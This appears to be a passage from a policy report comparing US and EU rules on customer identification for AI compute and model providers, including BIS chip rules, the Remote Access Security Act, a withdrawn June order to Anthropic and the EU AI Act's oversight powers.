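Proposals for compulsory customer checks have mostly concerned computing power rather than the use of finished models. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed these checks for companies that rent out AI chips. American export rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips but not from renting them online. Under the proposal, providers would identify customers who used enough computing power to train a leading model, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. Most customers would fall below that threshold.

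Monitoring how much computing power customers use would catch someone building a dangerous model, but not someone misusing an existing one. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for weeks, so the company supplying the computing power can recognise a training run by its size. A person asking Claude for an exploit uses very little computing power and looks like any other customer.

In January 2024, BIS proposed a broader rule, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use* summarises. American cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have had to run customer identification programmes. These were meant to identify foreign customers, but a provider can't know who is foreign without asking everyone, which is the problem Anthropic faced in June. The proposal covered services on which customers can run software they choose,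 so it wouldn't have applied to an ordinary chatbot. It doesn't appear to have become final.

The version of the *Remote Access Security Act* that the U.S. House passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 would let the Bureau of Industry and Security regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over a network. It wouldn't itself require anyone to identify customers. But its definition of remote access includes "negligent" access, so a provider that never asked who its customers were would be taking a legal risk.

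Whether the Act could apply to people who use models depends on the question left open in June. If a hosted model is an item under export law, BIS could require a licence for foreigners to use it, and the company would have to work out which users were foreign. If only chips, software and weights count, the main targets would be data centres. In statements quoted by Latham & Watkins, the bill's sponsors are mainly concerned with Chinese companies renting American chips. The Senate version mentions remote access for training models that can carry out offensive cyber operations, which again concerns developers more than users.

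The bill was before the Senate's banking committee in March. FDD Action, an advocacy group, was still urging its passage in late June in its endorsement, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and the bill doesn't appear to have become law since. It would at least require the department to tell congressional committees about planned regulations, their purpose and their economic effects, although the committees couldn't block the regulations.

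BIS has meanwhile acted under its existing powers. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) allows some chip exports to China and Macau if the recipient uses "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a further rule to stop companies from getting round chip controls by renting from data centres in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Data centres must therefore find out who ultimately owns their large customers.

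| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who would be checked | Does it require checks on users of hosted models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's proposal | Research proposal from 2023 | Customers renting large amounts of computing power | No |
| Cloud-customer rule | Proposed in 2024, apparently never final | Customers of cloud computing providers | No |
| January chip rule | Issued in 2026 | Remote users of certain chips exported to China or Macau | No |
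| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House, apparently not by the Senate | Foreigners who use controlled items remotely, if BIS writes rules | No, though later rules might |
| November chip rule | In force since 19 November | Companies renting significant computing power | No |
| June order to Anthropic | Withdrawn on 30 June | Everyone using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Not by name, but Anthropic couldn't serve Americans without them |

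None of the five general measures would directly make an AI company verify the people who use its models. The June order came closest, but it had no published rule on which documents to accept, how long to keep them or how a wrongly excluded user could appeal. FinCEN's rule at least specifies what banks must collect and when. An AI company that had to improvise nationality checks overnight would probably collect too much information or turn away too many people, because it would be penalized for letting in someone it should have excluded.

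### How does the European Union differ?

The EU's AI Act gives officials power over developers but does not treat users differently by nationality. RUSI points to Articles 91 and 92, which let the European Commission's AI Office demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to help. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, and it can restrict a model's availability in the EU.

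The Act doesn't require developers to identify their users. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies it lists restricting access to vetted users as one example of a safety measure, but developers can choose others. If a European tester has to show a passport to use Claude for security work, that is Anthropic's decision, and European privacy law limits what happens to the scan.

RUSI mainly contrasts a published law with the classified threshold in the American executive order. A developer can read in the Act what officials may ask for, and a court can check whether officials stayed within it. The code of practice is less clear, because it calls for outside evaluators to get "appropriate access" to models without defining the phrase. According to RUSI, developers have also been reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator.

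The American method was faster, as Lutnick's order took effect the same evening. A long consultation would have been dangerous if the jailbreak had enabled anyone to shut down a power grid. A law could allow an emergency halt but require the government to give reasons and submit to review within days. Anthropic says it would accept something similar, because it believes governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

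European law couldn't protect European users from the June order. The Commission can keep a model out of the EU, but it can't make an American company supply one that the US government has told it to withhold. RUSI expects such cut-offs to encourage other countries to build their own models or rely more on open-weight ones, which foreign governments can't switch off.
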